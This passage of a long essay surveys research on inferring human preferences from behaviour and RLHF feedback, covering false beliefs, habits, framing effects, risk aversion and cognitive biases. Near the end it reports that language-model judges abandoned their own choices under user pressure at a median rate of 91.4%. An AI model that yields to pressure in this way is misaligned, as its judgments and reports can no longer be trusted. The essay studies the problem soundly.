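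An assistant would need to know which explanation was right. It could help a noodle lover by mentioning the closure and finding another noodle shop. That would not help a diner who was avoiding doughnuts, and suggesting the shortest road to the café might leave them worse off.

In their second experiment, Evans and colleagues asked people to explain the diner's route in their own words, without telling them what the diner knew or liked. They showed the naive route to 31 people and the sophisticated route to 40, and matched the common explanations to properties of the modelled agent. For example, they matched "he thought the noodle shop was open" to a diner who put the chance that it was open above 85%. For the naive route, they matched the explanation that he didn't know about the nearer doughnut shop to a diner who put the chance that it was open below 15%.

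For both routes, the people and the model agreed on the three best explanations and ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above time inconsistency. The model gave time inconsistency a low score because even a time-inconsistent diner, whether naive or sophisticated, would take these routes only if the restaurants' utilities fell within a narrow range.

The agreement is a little less impressive than it looks, because the model's scores measure how well each property predicts the route, not how common the property is. If the prior on beliefs were uniform from 0 to 1, only 15% of diners would be sure enough that the noodle shop was open to count as mistaken. Including the priors could therefore change the ranking. The experiment still shows that people readily explain odd behaviour by ignorance when they aren't told what someone knows. In the first experiment, where participants knew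 that the diner was well informed, they favoured temptation as the explanation.

### Wrong beliefs about what actions do

People can be wrong about what their own actions will do, as when a driver brakes too late on ice. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed a way to infer such beliefs. They assume that a person acts almost optimally for an imagined set of rules about how actions change the world, called the person's internal dynamics. Their algorithm takes people's actions in tasks whose goals are already known and finds the internal dynamics that make those actions most likely. It then uses these dynamics to infer what the same people want in new tasks.

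The method relies heavily on known goals. If the algorithm sees someone attempt only one task, it can explain anything they do by supposing that they expect every action to take them straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues prevent this by using several tasks, or by assuming that the imagined rules resemble the real ones. In a simulated grid world, ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover the goals of misguided users, while an algorithm that first learned the users' internal dynamics succeeded. A method that tried to learn goals and dynamics at the same time did better than chance but much worse than the one that learned dynamics first.

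They also tested the idea on 12 people playing *Lunar Lander*, a game in which players fire thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The algorithm inferred that they were playing as if the game ran more slowly than it did. An assistant then took each player's input, worked out where the player expected it to move the craft, and chose the action whose real effect was closest to that:

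$$a_t = \underset{a}{\arg\min}\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T_{\text{believed}}(s' \mid s, a^{\text{player}}) \,\|\, T_{\text{real}}(s' \mid s, a)\big)$$

Here T gives the probabilities of the next state s′, and D measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. With this help, players crashed significantly less and landed successfully more often. Their agreement with the statement "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

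The players also felt they understood the game's physics better, with ratings rising from 4.58 to 6.00. But the assistant hadn't taught them any physics. It had made the craft behave more as they expected, which corrected the results of their belief without changing the belief.

The experiment doesn't establish that the players had false beliefs. Someone who understood the game perfectly but had slow reactions would also do better in a slower game, and Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that people may know the real rules but plan with simpler ones to save effort. The distinction hardly matters here, because everyone wanted to land between the flags. Stronger evidence of false beliefs comes from monkeys that used a brain-machine interface, which turns neural activity into movement. Golub, Yu and Chase (2015), in *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor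 control*, estimated the monkeys' internal models from that activity and found that mismatches between those models and the actual interface explained roughly 65% of movement errors.

A false belief can also distort what people say about someone else's actions. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, describe a robot vacuum cleaner that can't grip hardwood. An owner who doesn't know this may give it a low rating for skipping the living room, when it did the best it could. Gong and Zhang's method infers the owner's preferences and beliefs about the robot together. It assumes that people imagine the ideal behaviour for the robot they believe they have, then rate actual behaviour by how well it matches:

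$$\text{rating} = \text{top rating} \times \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi(a_i \mid s_i)\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here π is the probability that the imagined robot would take each action. If the top rating is 5 and the robot takes two actions with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it gets a 3.

In one simulation, the user wrongly believed that a robot's "up" command moved it down and its "down" command moved it up. Methods that assumed the user understood the controls inferred almost the reverse of the user's preferences. Gong and Zhang then asked people to rate a robot that fetches coffee and can use an umbrella in the rain, though using it risks spilling the coffee. Twelve people rated a humanoid robot and twelve rated a wheeled one. Those with the humanoid thought a spill more likely and cared more about the robot getting wet. Gong and Zhang's method correctly inferred this difference in concern, while a version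 that assumed accurate beliefs inferred the opposite. This is probably because someone who wants the robot to use an umbrella despite expecting a spill must care a lot about keeping it dry.

The participants' beliefs were false only because the researchers had decided that the humanoid would spill less. The groups were also small, and the researchers checked their preferences with a single question. But the experiment shows how assuming that someone knows the facts can reverse an inferred preference.

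Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, provide much better evidence that beliefs affect feedback. They asked 211 people to help an elf plan a route to a cookie across ground full of holes. A random half were told that the ground was firm, and the rest that it was slippery. Everyone had the same goal, but the groups differed in which routes they chose, how they corrected routes, and where they placed obstacles to make the elf replan. People's stated beliefs about slipping accounted for about 0.6 standard deviations of this effect on a grassy map and 0.3 on an icy one. The instructions also had an effect that those stated beliefs didn't explain, perhaps because one rating is a crude measure of a belief.

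Some false beliefs do less damage. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. The error in the inferred rewards depended more on how much the belief changed their behaviour than on how wrong the belief was. If someone misunderstands physics but still drives normally, a program can infer their destination.

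### Explaining every deviation by a belief

Neuroscientists have extended this idea in inverse rational control, where the researcher assumes that an animal acts optimally, apart from a little noise, for the world as it understands it. In *Inverse Rational Control*, Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018) tested the method on a simulated animal that visits two boxes where food appears and disappears. The animal can't see the food, but a coloured light on each box gives a rough clue to whether food is there. It believed that food disappeared at a rate of 0.1 per step from one box and 0.08 from the other, when the true rates were 0.05 and 0.04. From its actions and what it saw, the researchers recovered its false assumptions and the penalties it assigned to travelling and opening a box.

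*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (2019) extends the method to continuous movement and calls such agents "rational" even if their model of the task is wrong. The purpose is to understand how brains work, so the animal's mistakes are errors only in the descriptive sense.

The simulated animal's false belief can look like impatience, as can people's fear that a promised reward will fall through. The animal thinks food in the first box has a 35% chance of lasting ten steps, when the true figure is 60% (ignoring the chance that new food appears). Given this belief, it has good reason to hurry. Inverse rational control would tend to explain the hurry by a false belief, while the 2016 diner model, if it assumed accurate beliefs, would tend to explain it by discounting.

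### Goals and beliefs in judgments of short clips

Developers often train AI systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs or short clips of behaviour and a program infers a reward function from their choices. The usual model assumes that people add up the rewards they see in each clip. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) argue that people also consider what is likely to happen after a clip ends. For example, a chess player may prefer a clip in which a queen is captured even if they care only about winning.

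They propose a score with two parts:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The reward function r contains the person's goals. V is what the person expects to gain after the final state s_T, so it depends on their beliefs, which may be false.

In one example, a robot is looking for treasure on a grid. Clip A shows it moving one step left to the edge, and clip B shows it moving two steps right. Suppose the treasure adds 10 to the robot's reward, each step subtracts 1, and the treasure is five steps to the right of the robot's starting point. Someone who wrongly believes that the grid wraps around will think the left edge is only one step from the treasure.

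| Clip | Score if the person thinks the grid wraps around | Score if the person thinks it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| A, one step left | −1 + 9 = 8 | −1 + 4 = 3 |
| B, two steps right | −2 + 7 = 5 | −2 + 7 = 5 |

The two people make opposite choices but have the same r. A program can separate r from V because a square's reward, r, counts whenever the robot passes through it, while the person's expectations, V, count only for the square where a clip ends. If someone likes clips that end at the left edge but is indifferent to clips that only pass through it, the program can infer that they see the edge as a way to get something else.

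Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works under two conditions. A reward function must be able to represent the person's preferences over complete futures, and the person must prefer one clip to another exactly when they prefer the complete future they imagine following it. Under these conditions, any r and V that fit all the person's choices between clips include a correct r, even if the imagined futures are wrong. In a simulation on a grid of 25 squares, the program recovered the same goal from two simulated people with different beliefs, but needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to recover it accurately. It learned faster from pairs of clips with the same ending, because V then cancels out.

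The result depends on people judging clips in this way. They might instead score each move by how much worse it is than the best move they believe is available. If they do, and they are wrong about how the world works, none of the three models Marklund and Van Roy compare reliably recovers those people's goals. Their paper tests the method only on simulated people, so it doesn't show which rule real people follow.

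Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider people's beliefs about how capable the trained machine will be. A person may prefer a fast route along a cliff to a slow route inland, assuming that the car will drive perfectly. If the car learns this preference but drives badly, it may go over the edge. In a simplified setting, Dandekar and colleagues prove that misjudging an action's value by δ can reduce the machine's total expected reward by at most δ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the loss can be as much as ten times the misjudgment.

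The test used simulated raters and a grid with cliffs, where the machine sometimes moves at random. The table shows the trained machine's average reward.

| Chance of a random move | Rater assumes the machine never errs | Rater knows the true chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 7.92 |
| 0.1 | 3.11 | 1.47 |
| 0.3 | −4.07 | −3.70 |
| 0.5 | −8.45 | −7.36 |

Accurate beliefs usually helped, but when the machine erred 10% of the time, the rater who thought it was perfect trained it better than one with an accurate belief. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief as the one that leads raters to give the most useful feedback, and they also describe it as accurate. Their own experiment suggests that an accurate belief doesn't always produce the most useful feedback, so "correcting" a belief in their sense may not mean making it more accurate.

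They then recruited people to compare pairs of driving videos, one faster and one more cautious. Beforehand, some participants watched the car drive well, some watched it crash, and some watched neither. After excluding inattentive participants and balancing the groups, they analysed 138 people. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from those who had seen neither. The researchers interpret the result as a change in beliefs about the car, and participants' written comments support this. But watching a crash could also make people care more about safety, which would be a change in preference.

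Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing raters examples of how the machine currently behaves. They count this as manipulation if the examples are unrepresentative, because a developer could show examples that hide failures to get the feedback it wants.

### The case for correcting beliefs

People choose many things as a means to something else. The diner takes the long road to eat noodles, falsely believing that the shop is open, so the walk can't achieve its purpose. An assistant that corrects this belief serves the diner's own aim, and doesn't need to judge whether noodles are worth wanting.

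This reasoning is central to informed-preference accounts, which say that what is good for people is what they would want if they knew the facts. Harsanyi's *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* distinguishes actual preferences from informed ones. Elsewhere, Harsanyi describes a person's true preferences as those they would have if fully informed and perfectly logical. Richard Brandt held that a desire is irrational if the person would lose it after vividly and repeatedly considering the relevant facts. Peter Railton asked what a fully informed version of a person would want their actual, less informed self to want. His version avoids implying that a traveller doesn't need a guidebook just because their fully informed self would already know the way.

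Philosophers have raised several objections to theories of informed preference. It is doubtful that anyone could vividly know what it is like to live both as a monk and as a parent of four and compare the two fairly, since each experience might change how they saw the other. Facts can also change desires without giving a reason to change them. A vivid account of digestion might put someone off dinner without showing that dinner was bad for them. And if being "perfectly logical" includes caring equally about all times, these theories will remove discounting as well as ignorance.

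To correct for the noodle lover's false belief, an assistant replaces only that belief and keeps the utilities as they were, so it doesn't need an all-knowing version of the noodle lover. The objection about perfect logic doesn't apply either, because the noodle lover's reasoning was fine. But keeping the utilities fixed assumes that the noodle lover's wants don't also depend on the belief.

### When a belief is more than a means

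Suppose someone with a family history of an incurable disease declines a genetic test and lives as if they were healthy. They know they might be ill and would rather not know more. In the 2016 model, utility depends on the state of the world and the person's actions, but not on what the person believes. Under that model, a planner that doesn't discount has no reason to refuse free information, so the refusal would need another explanation, perhaps a low estimate of the risk. An assistant that "corrected" that estimate would tell the person more about their risk, which is what they were trying to avoid.

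An assistant might help by acting on the truth without mentioning it, as the *Lunar Lander* assistant did. It could encourage the person to write a will and buy insurance. But the lander's pilots would presumably have been happy to learn about gravity, whereas this person would be following plans based on a fact that someone was hiding from them, and might guess it from the advice.

A correction can also remove the preference it was supposed to serve. A woman might spend her weekends restoring a house because she believes her great-grandfather built it. He didn't, and she would lose interest if she found out. If her aim is to preserve her family's history, the false belief undermines that aim and she would want to know the truth. If she values the absorbing work, the truth would take away something she enjoys and give her nothing in return. Her behaviour is the same in both cases. A model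 that assigns the value to the house's history will recommend telling her, and a model that assigns it to the work may not. The argument from means to ends can't settle which model is right, because it starts from an end that has already been identified.

### Whose facts

A program can only judge a belief false by comparing it with some account of the world, and experts sometimes disagree about which account is right. Suppose a patient values a successful operation at 10, a failed one at −6 and no operation at 0. The patient thinks the chance of success is 40%, which makes the operation worth 0.4, so they choose to have it. Some surgeons would put the chance at 60% and others at 30%. An assistant that uses 60% will support the patient's choice, but one that uses 30% will value the operation at −1.2 and treat the choice as a mistake. Both assistants use the patient's own values, so each developer,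 by choosing which expert to rely on, has decided what the patient's "informed" preference is.

The assistant may also be wrong. For example, a route planner's map may show a bridge as open when it closed yesterday. If a local cyclist goes the long way round, a planner that treats its map as the truth will infer that the cyclist is misinformed or likes long rides. Reddy and colleagues assume that the real dynamics are known, as do Gong and Zhang, so their methods treat any disagreement as the person's mistake.

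*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies reward inference when the machine's own estimate of the situation is imperfect. In its simulations, more human feedback improved the inferred rewards, but larger errors in the machine's estimates tended to make the rewards harder to infer.

A better program would treat the detour as evidence that the bridge is closed. Suppose the map is right 95% of the time, and 10% of cyclists avoid the bridge when it is open and 90% when it is closed. One cyclist's detour should raise the probability that the bridge is closed from 5% to 32%, and a second, independent detour should raise it to 81%. A program that assigns no chance of error to its map will never make this update, however many cyclists take the detour. Marklund and Van Roy's method is less vulnerable to this problem because, under its assumptions,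 a program can infer the person's goal without first determining whose beliefs about the world are correct. The program would still need an accurate map to act on that goal.

### Compared with correcting impatience

Correcting false beliefs is better justified than removing discounting. As with limited foresight, an assistant can tell the person the facts and let them choose again. The noodle lover would want to know about the closure whether asked at the start, at the locked door or afterwards. The assistant therefore doesn't have to choose between conflicting rankings, as it does with the diner tempted by a doughnut.

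Correcting a belief still requires normative assumptions. The developer has to assume that the belief matters to the person only as a guide to action, that the program has identified the right goal, and that the program's source of facts deserves more trust than the person's. These assumptions are safe when someone wrongly believes a noodle shop is open, but much less safe when the belief concerns a genetic test or a disputed operation.

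The stronger justification also gives modellers an incentive to blame too much behaviour on false beliefs. A modeller who attributes a smoker's habit to ignorance of the risks can describe any intervention as helping the smoker get what they want, but many smokers know the risks. If an assistant tells smokers the facts, they can show that the model was wrong by continuing to smoke, which they can't do if it silently acts on what they would supposedly want if they knew better.

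## What is left as preference and what is called noise

A program can set aside only the errors its model can represent. It usually has to explain any other departure from the ideal by adjusting the utility function or lowering the noise parameter α, as the optimal-plus-noise model did with Alice's procrastination. Occasionally a false belief, or a bias the model does include, happens to fit too. The program therefore counts much of what people do as preference, even though nobody has judged that it should.

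### How a habit becomes a taste

Suppose a commuter has driven the same route home for months, and when a shortcut opens, he keeps to the old route out of habit. The 2016 diner model has no parameter for habit. If a similar program holds α at 1 and he takes the old route on 18 of the next 20 days, the best-fitting utilities put that route 2.2 units above the shortcut, because ln(18/2) is about 2.2. The program therefore treats his habit as a preference for the longer drive.

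The result changes if other trips have already shown how much he values his time. If they imply that the shortcut is worth 2 units more to him than the old route, the program can adjust only α. If he then takes the shortcut on 12 days and forgets it on 8, the best-fitting α is 0.2, and the program treats him as careless. If it uses the same α for all his decisions, it will also predict his other decisions less confidently. But noise explains 18 days on the old route no better than it explained the smoker's daily cigarette, so the program tends to count regular habits as tastes and irregular ones as noise.

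Repetition can be poor evidence of wanting something. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) describes an experiment in which rats learned to press a lever for food before the researcher paired the food with illness. Moderately trained rats then stopped pressing, but extensively trained rats continued. A program given only the lever presses would infer that the extensively trained rats still wanted the food.

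Gershman and colleagues tested whether people allow for habits when they predict each other's behaviour. They showed 264 adults a map on which someone took the shortest way home either two or eight times before a shortcut opened. Most participants predicted that he would use the shortcut (94% after two trips and 86% after eight). When he took the old route instead, 43% of those who had seen two trips and 57% of those who had seen eight explained it with words such as "routine" or "autopilot".

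People evidently have the concept of habit, but they may apply it too rarely. In a virtual maze study that the paper cites, most participants overlooked half of the available shortcuts after nine repetitions. This is a problem for the 2016 diner paper, which checks a program against human onlookers, because if the onlookers underestimate habit, a program that agrees with them will too.

A framing effect is a change in what people choose that comes only from how the options are presented. Evans and colleagues list framing effects among systematic human biases in their introduction, but do not include them in their model.

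*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes a classic example in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None of them mentioned position as a reason. A shop might sell two identical kinds of stockings and always put kind A on the right. If position alone makes customers four times as likely to choose A as the other kind, a program with α at 1 will infer that A is worth 1.4 units more to them.

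In a second shop, which shuffles the display, the same customers choose each kind half the time, and the program correctly infers that they have no preference. But suppose A is better, and customers would choose it four times as often as the other kind if position had no effect. They will choose A 94% of the time when it is on the right and 50% when it is on the left, or 72% overall. The program then infers odds of only 2.6 to 1 in favour of A, instead of 4 to 1, because it has treated the effect of position as noise. The customers have the same bias in both shops, but the program treats it as preference or as noise depending on how the shop arranges its shelves.

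Evans and colleagues' model would treat a liking for the right-hand end of a table as either a preference or noise, because it has no other category for it. They don't argue that this liking deserves respect. Steinhardt and Evans give an even odder example, in which a program infers that someone who keeps forgetting their passwords intends to reset them.

Some of this sorting can happen before inference begins. In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex, and a program learns from a video of the incident. If the software that labels the video counts the reflex as an action, the program will treat it as evidence of the pilot's values.

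### Where different works put risk aversion

Researchers also classify the same trait in different ways. Majumdar, Singh and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models*, treat caution about risk as something for a robot to learn and copy. Their model keeps it separate from the cost function, which is a utility function with the sign reversed. The person evaluates an uncertain cost Z by

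$$\rho(Z) = \max_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathbb{E}_p[Z]$$

where 𝒫 is a set of probability distributions, and the person acts as if the worst one in the set were true. If the set contains only the real probabilities, the person is risk-neutral and cares only about the average cost. If it contains every possible distribution, they always prepare for the worst.

Ten people played a driving game to test the model. They had to follow a car as closely as possible without passing it. Every two seconds the car made one of five manoeuvres, chosen at random, and it slowed down sharply only 2.5% of the time. One participant dropped well back before each manoeuvre and then closed the gap, while another stayed close throughout.

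Suppose a collision counts as a loss of 100 and dropping back as a loss of 5. If the true chance of sharp slowing is 2.5%, staying close has an expected loss of 2.5, so a risk-neutral driver stays close. A driver whose set of probabilities includes a 10% chance of sharp slowing counts the loss as 10 and drops back. Trained on a minute of data from each participant, the model predicted following distance better than a risk-neutral model for eight of the ten, by up to about 30%. For one of the other two, its error was twice the risk-neutral model's.

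Majumdar and colleagues infer what they call the driver's "risk preferences". Their formula follows from four axioms that other researchers had proposed as conditions for rational risk assessment. Although these preferences are not part of the cost function, they aren't an error in the sense used here, because the robot keeps them when it acts. A car driving for the cautious participant would also drop back.

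Other researchers have classed risk aversion as a bias. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* (2019), which examines whether a program could learn people's biases from data, lists Majumdar and colleagues' work alongside work on myopia and hyperbolic discounting as a way to account for a "systematic" bias. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) includes risk aversion and myopia among the biases that could affect people who rate AI outputs. It suggests either avoiding situations with extreme bias or correcting for the bias by "inverting" a model of human behaviour, and cites the 2016 diner paper for the second approach. But that paper's model has no parameter for risk aversion, so someone would first have to add one and decide whether to discard what it measured.

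The Google DeepMind paper gives a standard by describing biases as sometimes leading to decisions that people would not endorse "upon deeper reflection". It is far from obvious that the cautious driver would disown the habit of dropping back. The case for correcting raters is stronger, because they judge answers meant for other people, and their own caution may not suit those people. But that reason depends on the rater's job and wouldn't justify removing caution from someone's choices about their own life.

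A model that leaves out attitudes to risk can produce strange explanations of behaviour. *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (Singh, Lacotte and colleagues, 2017) discusses the Ellsberg paradox, in which one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls and another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to draw from the first urn if red wins $10, and they still prefer it if black does.

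Singh and colleagues point out that no utility function for winning and losing can explain both choices, because the first choice implies that the second urn has fewer red balls and the second choice implies that it has fewer black ones. A program without a parameter for ambiguity could treat the choices as noise. If it can assign utilities to actions, as the diner model can, it could also infer that people like the first urn itself.

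Papers also classify loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than gains, in different ways. *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2017) builds it into the agent's value function and estimates its parameters from behaviour. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulate it as a bias by passing every reward r through a function f that shrinks large amounts and can magnify losses. They note that this is equivalent to solving the same problem with f(r) as the reward. A person with this bias would therefore behave exactly like an unbiased person with a different utility function.

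Chan and colleagues also simulate pessimists, who overestimate the chance of bad outcomes. They count this as an irrationality, although it is close to what Majumdar and colleagues' cautious driver does.

| Trait | Work | Placement |
|---|---|---|
| Caution about risk | Majumdar and colleagues | A preference, held outside the cost function and copied |
| Caution about risk | *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming* | A systematic bias |
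| Caution about risk | *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | A possible bias of human raters |
| Extra weight on bad outcomes | Chan and colleagues | An irrationality (pessimism) |
| Extra weight on losses | *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* | Part of the agent's value function |
| Extra weight on losses | Chan and colleagues | An irrationality (prospect bias) |

### What a known bias reveals and an omitted one costs

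Chan and colleagues wanted to measure how much irrationality harms inference. Real people wouldn't do for this, because researchers can't assign someone a bias or check an inferred utility function against the true one. They therefore simulated people by altering the Bellman equation, which defines the value V of a state s for an ideal agent:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

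The agent picks the action with the highest average of immediate reward plus discounted future value. It can get any part of this calculation wrong.

| Part altered | Simulated irrationality |
|---|---|
| Choice of the best action | Softmax noise |
| Probabilities P | Illusion of control; optimism or pessimism |
| Rewards r | Prospect bias |
| Adding up rewards over time | Attention to the most intense moment |
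| Discounting | A lower constant factor γ; a fixed horizon; hyperbolic discounting |

An agent with a lower constant discount factor is steadily impatient, which the diner model can't represent. Chan and colleagues count this impatience as irrational because the agent's discount factor is below the one they chose as correct, which was 0.99 in their first experiment.

That experiment used 20 small random worlds, each with 64 candidate reward functions. A program that knew the exact type and strength of each simulated person's bias watched up to 30 steps of behaviour. Every type except prospect bias had at least one strength at which the program learned more than it could from a perfectly rational person. With 30 steps, optimism was the most informative bias. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of irrationality, because it uses the best strength of each type, and extreme strengths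 often made inference worse.

A bias can help an AI infer preferences because rational people with different goals often do the same thing. In a grid world with two rewards and some holes in the ice, a rational agent always detours to the larger reward, whether the smaller one is worth 1 or nothing. A myopic agent goes for the smaller reward only if it is worth something, so its path shows which is true. Noise can also help by showing how much better one option is than another. A perfect chooser always takes the better option, whether it is better by 1 unit or by 3, but a softmax chooser with α at 1 takes it 73% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second.

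Chan and colleagues found the same effect when a simulated driver had to merge between two cars. With four candidate reward functions, a guess would give the true one a probability of 25%, and the program did no better when the driver planned seven steps ahead. The typical probability it gave the true function rose to 44% when the driver planned five steps ahead and 50% when the driver planned three. The short-sighted drivers were more informative because those who cared most about speed overtook by leaving the road. Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act myopically when they demonstrate a task to a robot.

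The benefits disappear if the program gets the bias wrong. When it assumed that biased people were rational apart from softmax noise, its inferences could be worse than its prior. In the grid world, a myopic person may take a small reward because the larger one is beyond their horizon, and the program infers that the larger reward can't be worth much more.

An approximate model was often enough to avoid this. In many cases the program did better than under the softmax assumption when it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It also did better when it confused a fixed horizon with steep discounting. A later paper, *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proves that an arbitrarily small mistake about how people behave can, in the worst case, cause a large error in the inferred rewards. In its experiments, though, the error consistently fell as the model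 of the person improved.

These are good reasons to model a known bias, and they show that leaving one out can do real damage. They can't show which traits are biases, because the researchers decided that when they wrote the simulation. Prospect bias is the clearest example. If the true reward had been f(r), the same behaviour would have been rational, and a program would have been wrong to correct for it.

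### Biases in human feedback

Two studies from 2026 apply these questions to the feedback that people give when they compare AI outputs. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, use the noise parameter to remove biases that it would normally fail to explain. They call it the rationality parameter, β, and most developers give it one fixed value for all comparisons. Horter and colleagues instead ask a language model to estimate the probability D that a bias influenced each choice, and then set

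$$\beta = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(c - D)}}$$

where c is a threshold and m sets how sharply β falls once D passes it. A choice that looks biased gets a β near 0 and has little influence on the reward model.

One of their examples is the Linda problem. Linda is an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and most people think she is more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

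The main test used about 29,000 cases designed to trigger such biases, each reduced to a correct answer and a biased one. Simulated annotators preferred the biased answer three times as often as the correct one. Before training on these choices, a language model gave the correct answer 42.4% of the time. After training with a variable β, it did so 67.6% of the time, while models trained with a fixed β did so about 1.7% of the time.

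The fixed values of β failed because three votes outweigh one whenever all four have the same β. But if β is 0.1 for each biased choice and 0.9 for the correct one, the correct choice outweighs the three biased ones, whose combined weight is roughly 0.3. The majority's choices would normally have gone into the utility function, but here they count as noise because a language model has judged them to be biased.

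The method depends on the accuracy of that judgment. For the 21 kinds of bias the judge identified more than 85% of the time, the variable β improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed one. For the four it identified less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most one point. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its scores there.

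Horter and colleagues acknowledge "the risk of paternalism" in letting a language model overrule what people explicitly chose. They defend this by saying they reinterpret choices only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is convincing for the Linda problem, where the correct answer follows from probability theory. It is less convincing for other traits they list as biases, such as hyperbolic discounting and greater sensitivity to losses than to gains. Experiments have shown that people have these traits, but no experiment establishes how much someone should mind a loss.

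They also assume that people hold true preferences which a bias can obscure. Wu's experiments cast some doubt on that. Wu asked 50 people to choose the better of two AI responses in 20 trials each. On four trials, Wu then showed them the response they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked them to explain why. Participants pointed out the swap in only 9% of the 200 cases, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. One person had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but then praised the other response as "specific and accurate", although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

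The 91% figure for missed swaps doesn't mean that 91% of preferences are arbitrary, because Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the response wasn't the one they had chosen. Some people may have noticed and kept quiet, and some justified the swapped response with reasons that fitted their original choice. Others may have thought the two responses were about equally good. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, which suggests that many of the pairs were close.

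The result is still awkward for inverse planning, because a model with a utility function and noise cannot represent someone who hasn't yet formed a preference. The experimenter may even create the preference. Wu cites earlier work in which people who had unknowingly accepted a swapped photograph of a face tended to favour that face later. A program given only the later choices would infer a stable taste.

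Wu also deliberately reversed some of the labels used to train reward models. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected responses halved with 16.3% of labels wrong for a small model and 32.6% for a larger one. With 10% wrong, the small model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points, so a developer who checked accuracy alone would probably not notice the errors. Because Wu introduced these errors on purpose, the figures measure the harm wrong labels would do, not how common they are in ordinary annotation.

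Replacing people with language models may not help. Wu tested fifteen models as judges. Nine almost always objected when told calmly that they had chosen the response they had not chosen. But when a user pressed the models to reconsider a choice, they gave in at a median rate of 91.4% among the thirteen that Wu tested properly.

### Whether a short list of errors is cautious

A modeller could defend a short list of errors as a form of restraint. A program with a parameter for every bias in the psychology textbooks could dismiss almost anyone's choices as mistakes. A program that may set aside only a few well-documented biases has less room to do this, and it will serve unusual tastes that a longer list might have classed as errors. Horter and colleagues' results give some support to a short list, since their method did little good where its judge couldn't recognise the bias.

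Leaving a trait off the list of biases doesn't reliably protect it. If the trait shows up irregularly, as a wish for variety might, the program may ignore it as noise. If it shows up regularly, the program puts it in the utility function, and an assistant will then promote it. For example, if a commuter regularly takes the long way home, his navigation system would keep sending him that way and might look for longer routes in other cities. Chan and colleagues' simulations also show that omitting a bias can distort the program's estimates of everything else the person wants.

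The lists also don't come from a theory of which deviations are errors. Evans and colleagues modelled two deviations as a first step, and Chan and colleagues chose ones that they could write as changes to the Bellman equation. Christiano objects in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* that treating people as imperfect optimisers gives no guidance on how to separate the "good" part of their decisions from the "bad" part. A short list doesn't solve that problem for any trait it leaves out.

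Whether leaving a trait alone is cautious depends on how harmful each mistake would be. Suppose the commuter's old route takes five minutes longer. If he drives it from habit, switching him to the shortcut saves five minutes. If he loves the view, switching him leaves him worse off by the equivalent of 15 minutes. The assistant should switch him only if it is more than 75% sure that he is acting from habit, so leaving him alone is a sensible default.

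Suppose a saver keeps money in an account that pays £300 a year less than an otherwise similar one. If the cause is inertia, moving the money gains the saver £300. If the saver is attached to the bank, moving it leaves them worse off by the equivalent of £20. The assistant should act, or at least ask, if the chance of inertia is more than about 6%. A program with no parameter for habit puts that chance at zero in both cases, however much behaviour it observes.

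## Whether behaviour can show which deviations are errors

In 2018, Mindermann and Armstrong showed in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of behaviour is enough for a program to learn both what people want and how they fail to get it. If a program could learn both from behaviour alone, modellers wouldn't need to list errors for it. It might discover that a commuter's old route is a habit and a smoker's cigarette a temptation, without anyone having described habits or temptations to it.

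### Explanations that fit perfectly

Mindermann and Armstrong assume that the program already knows what a person would do in every possible situation, so it has nothing left to learn by watching. It has to explain this behaviour, written π, with a utility function R and a planner p. The planner can be any rule that turns utility functions into behaviour, including an absurd one. A pair fits the person if

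$$p(R) = \pi$$

For any utility function, there is a planner that, paired with it, produces the observed behaviour π. The easiest to construct is a planner that ignores utilities and always produces π. Behaviour therefore can't rule out any utility function unless the observer already knows something about the planner.

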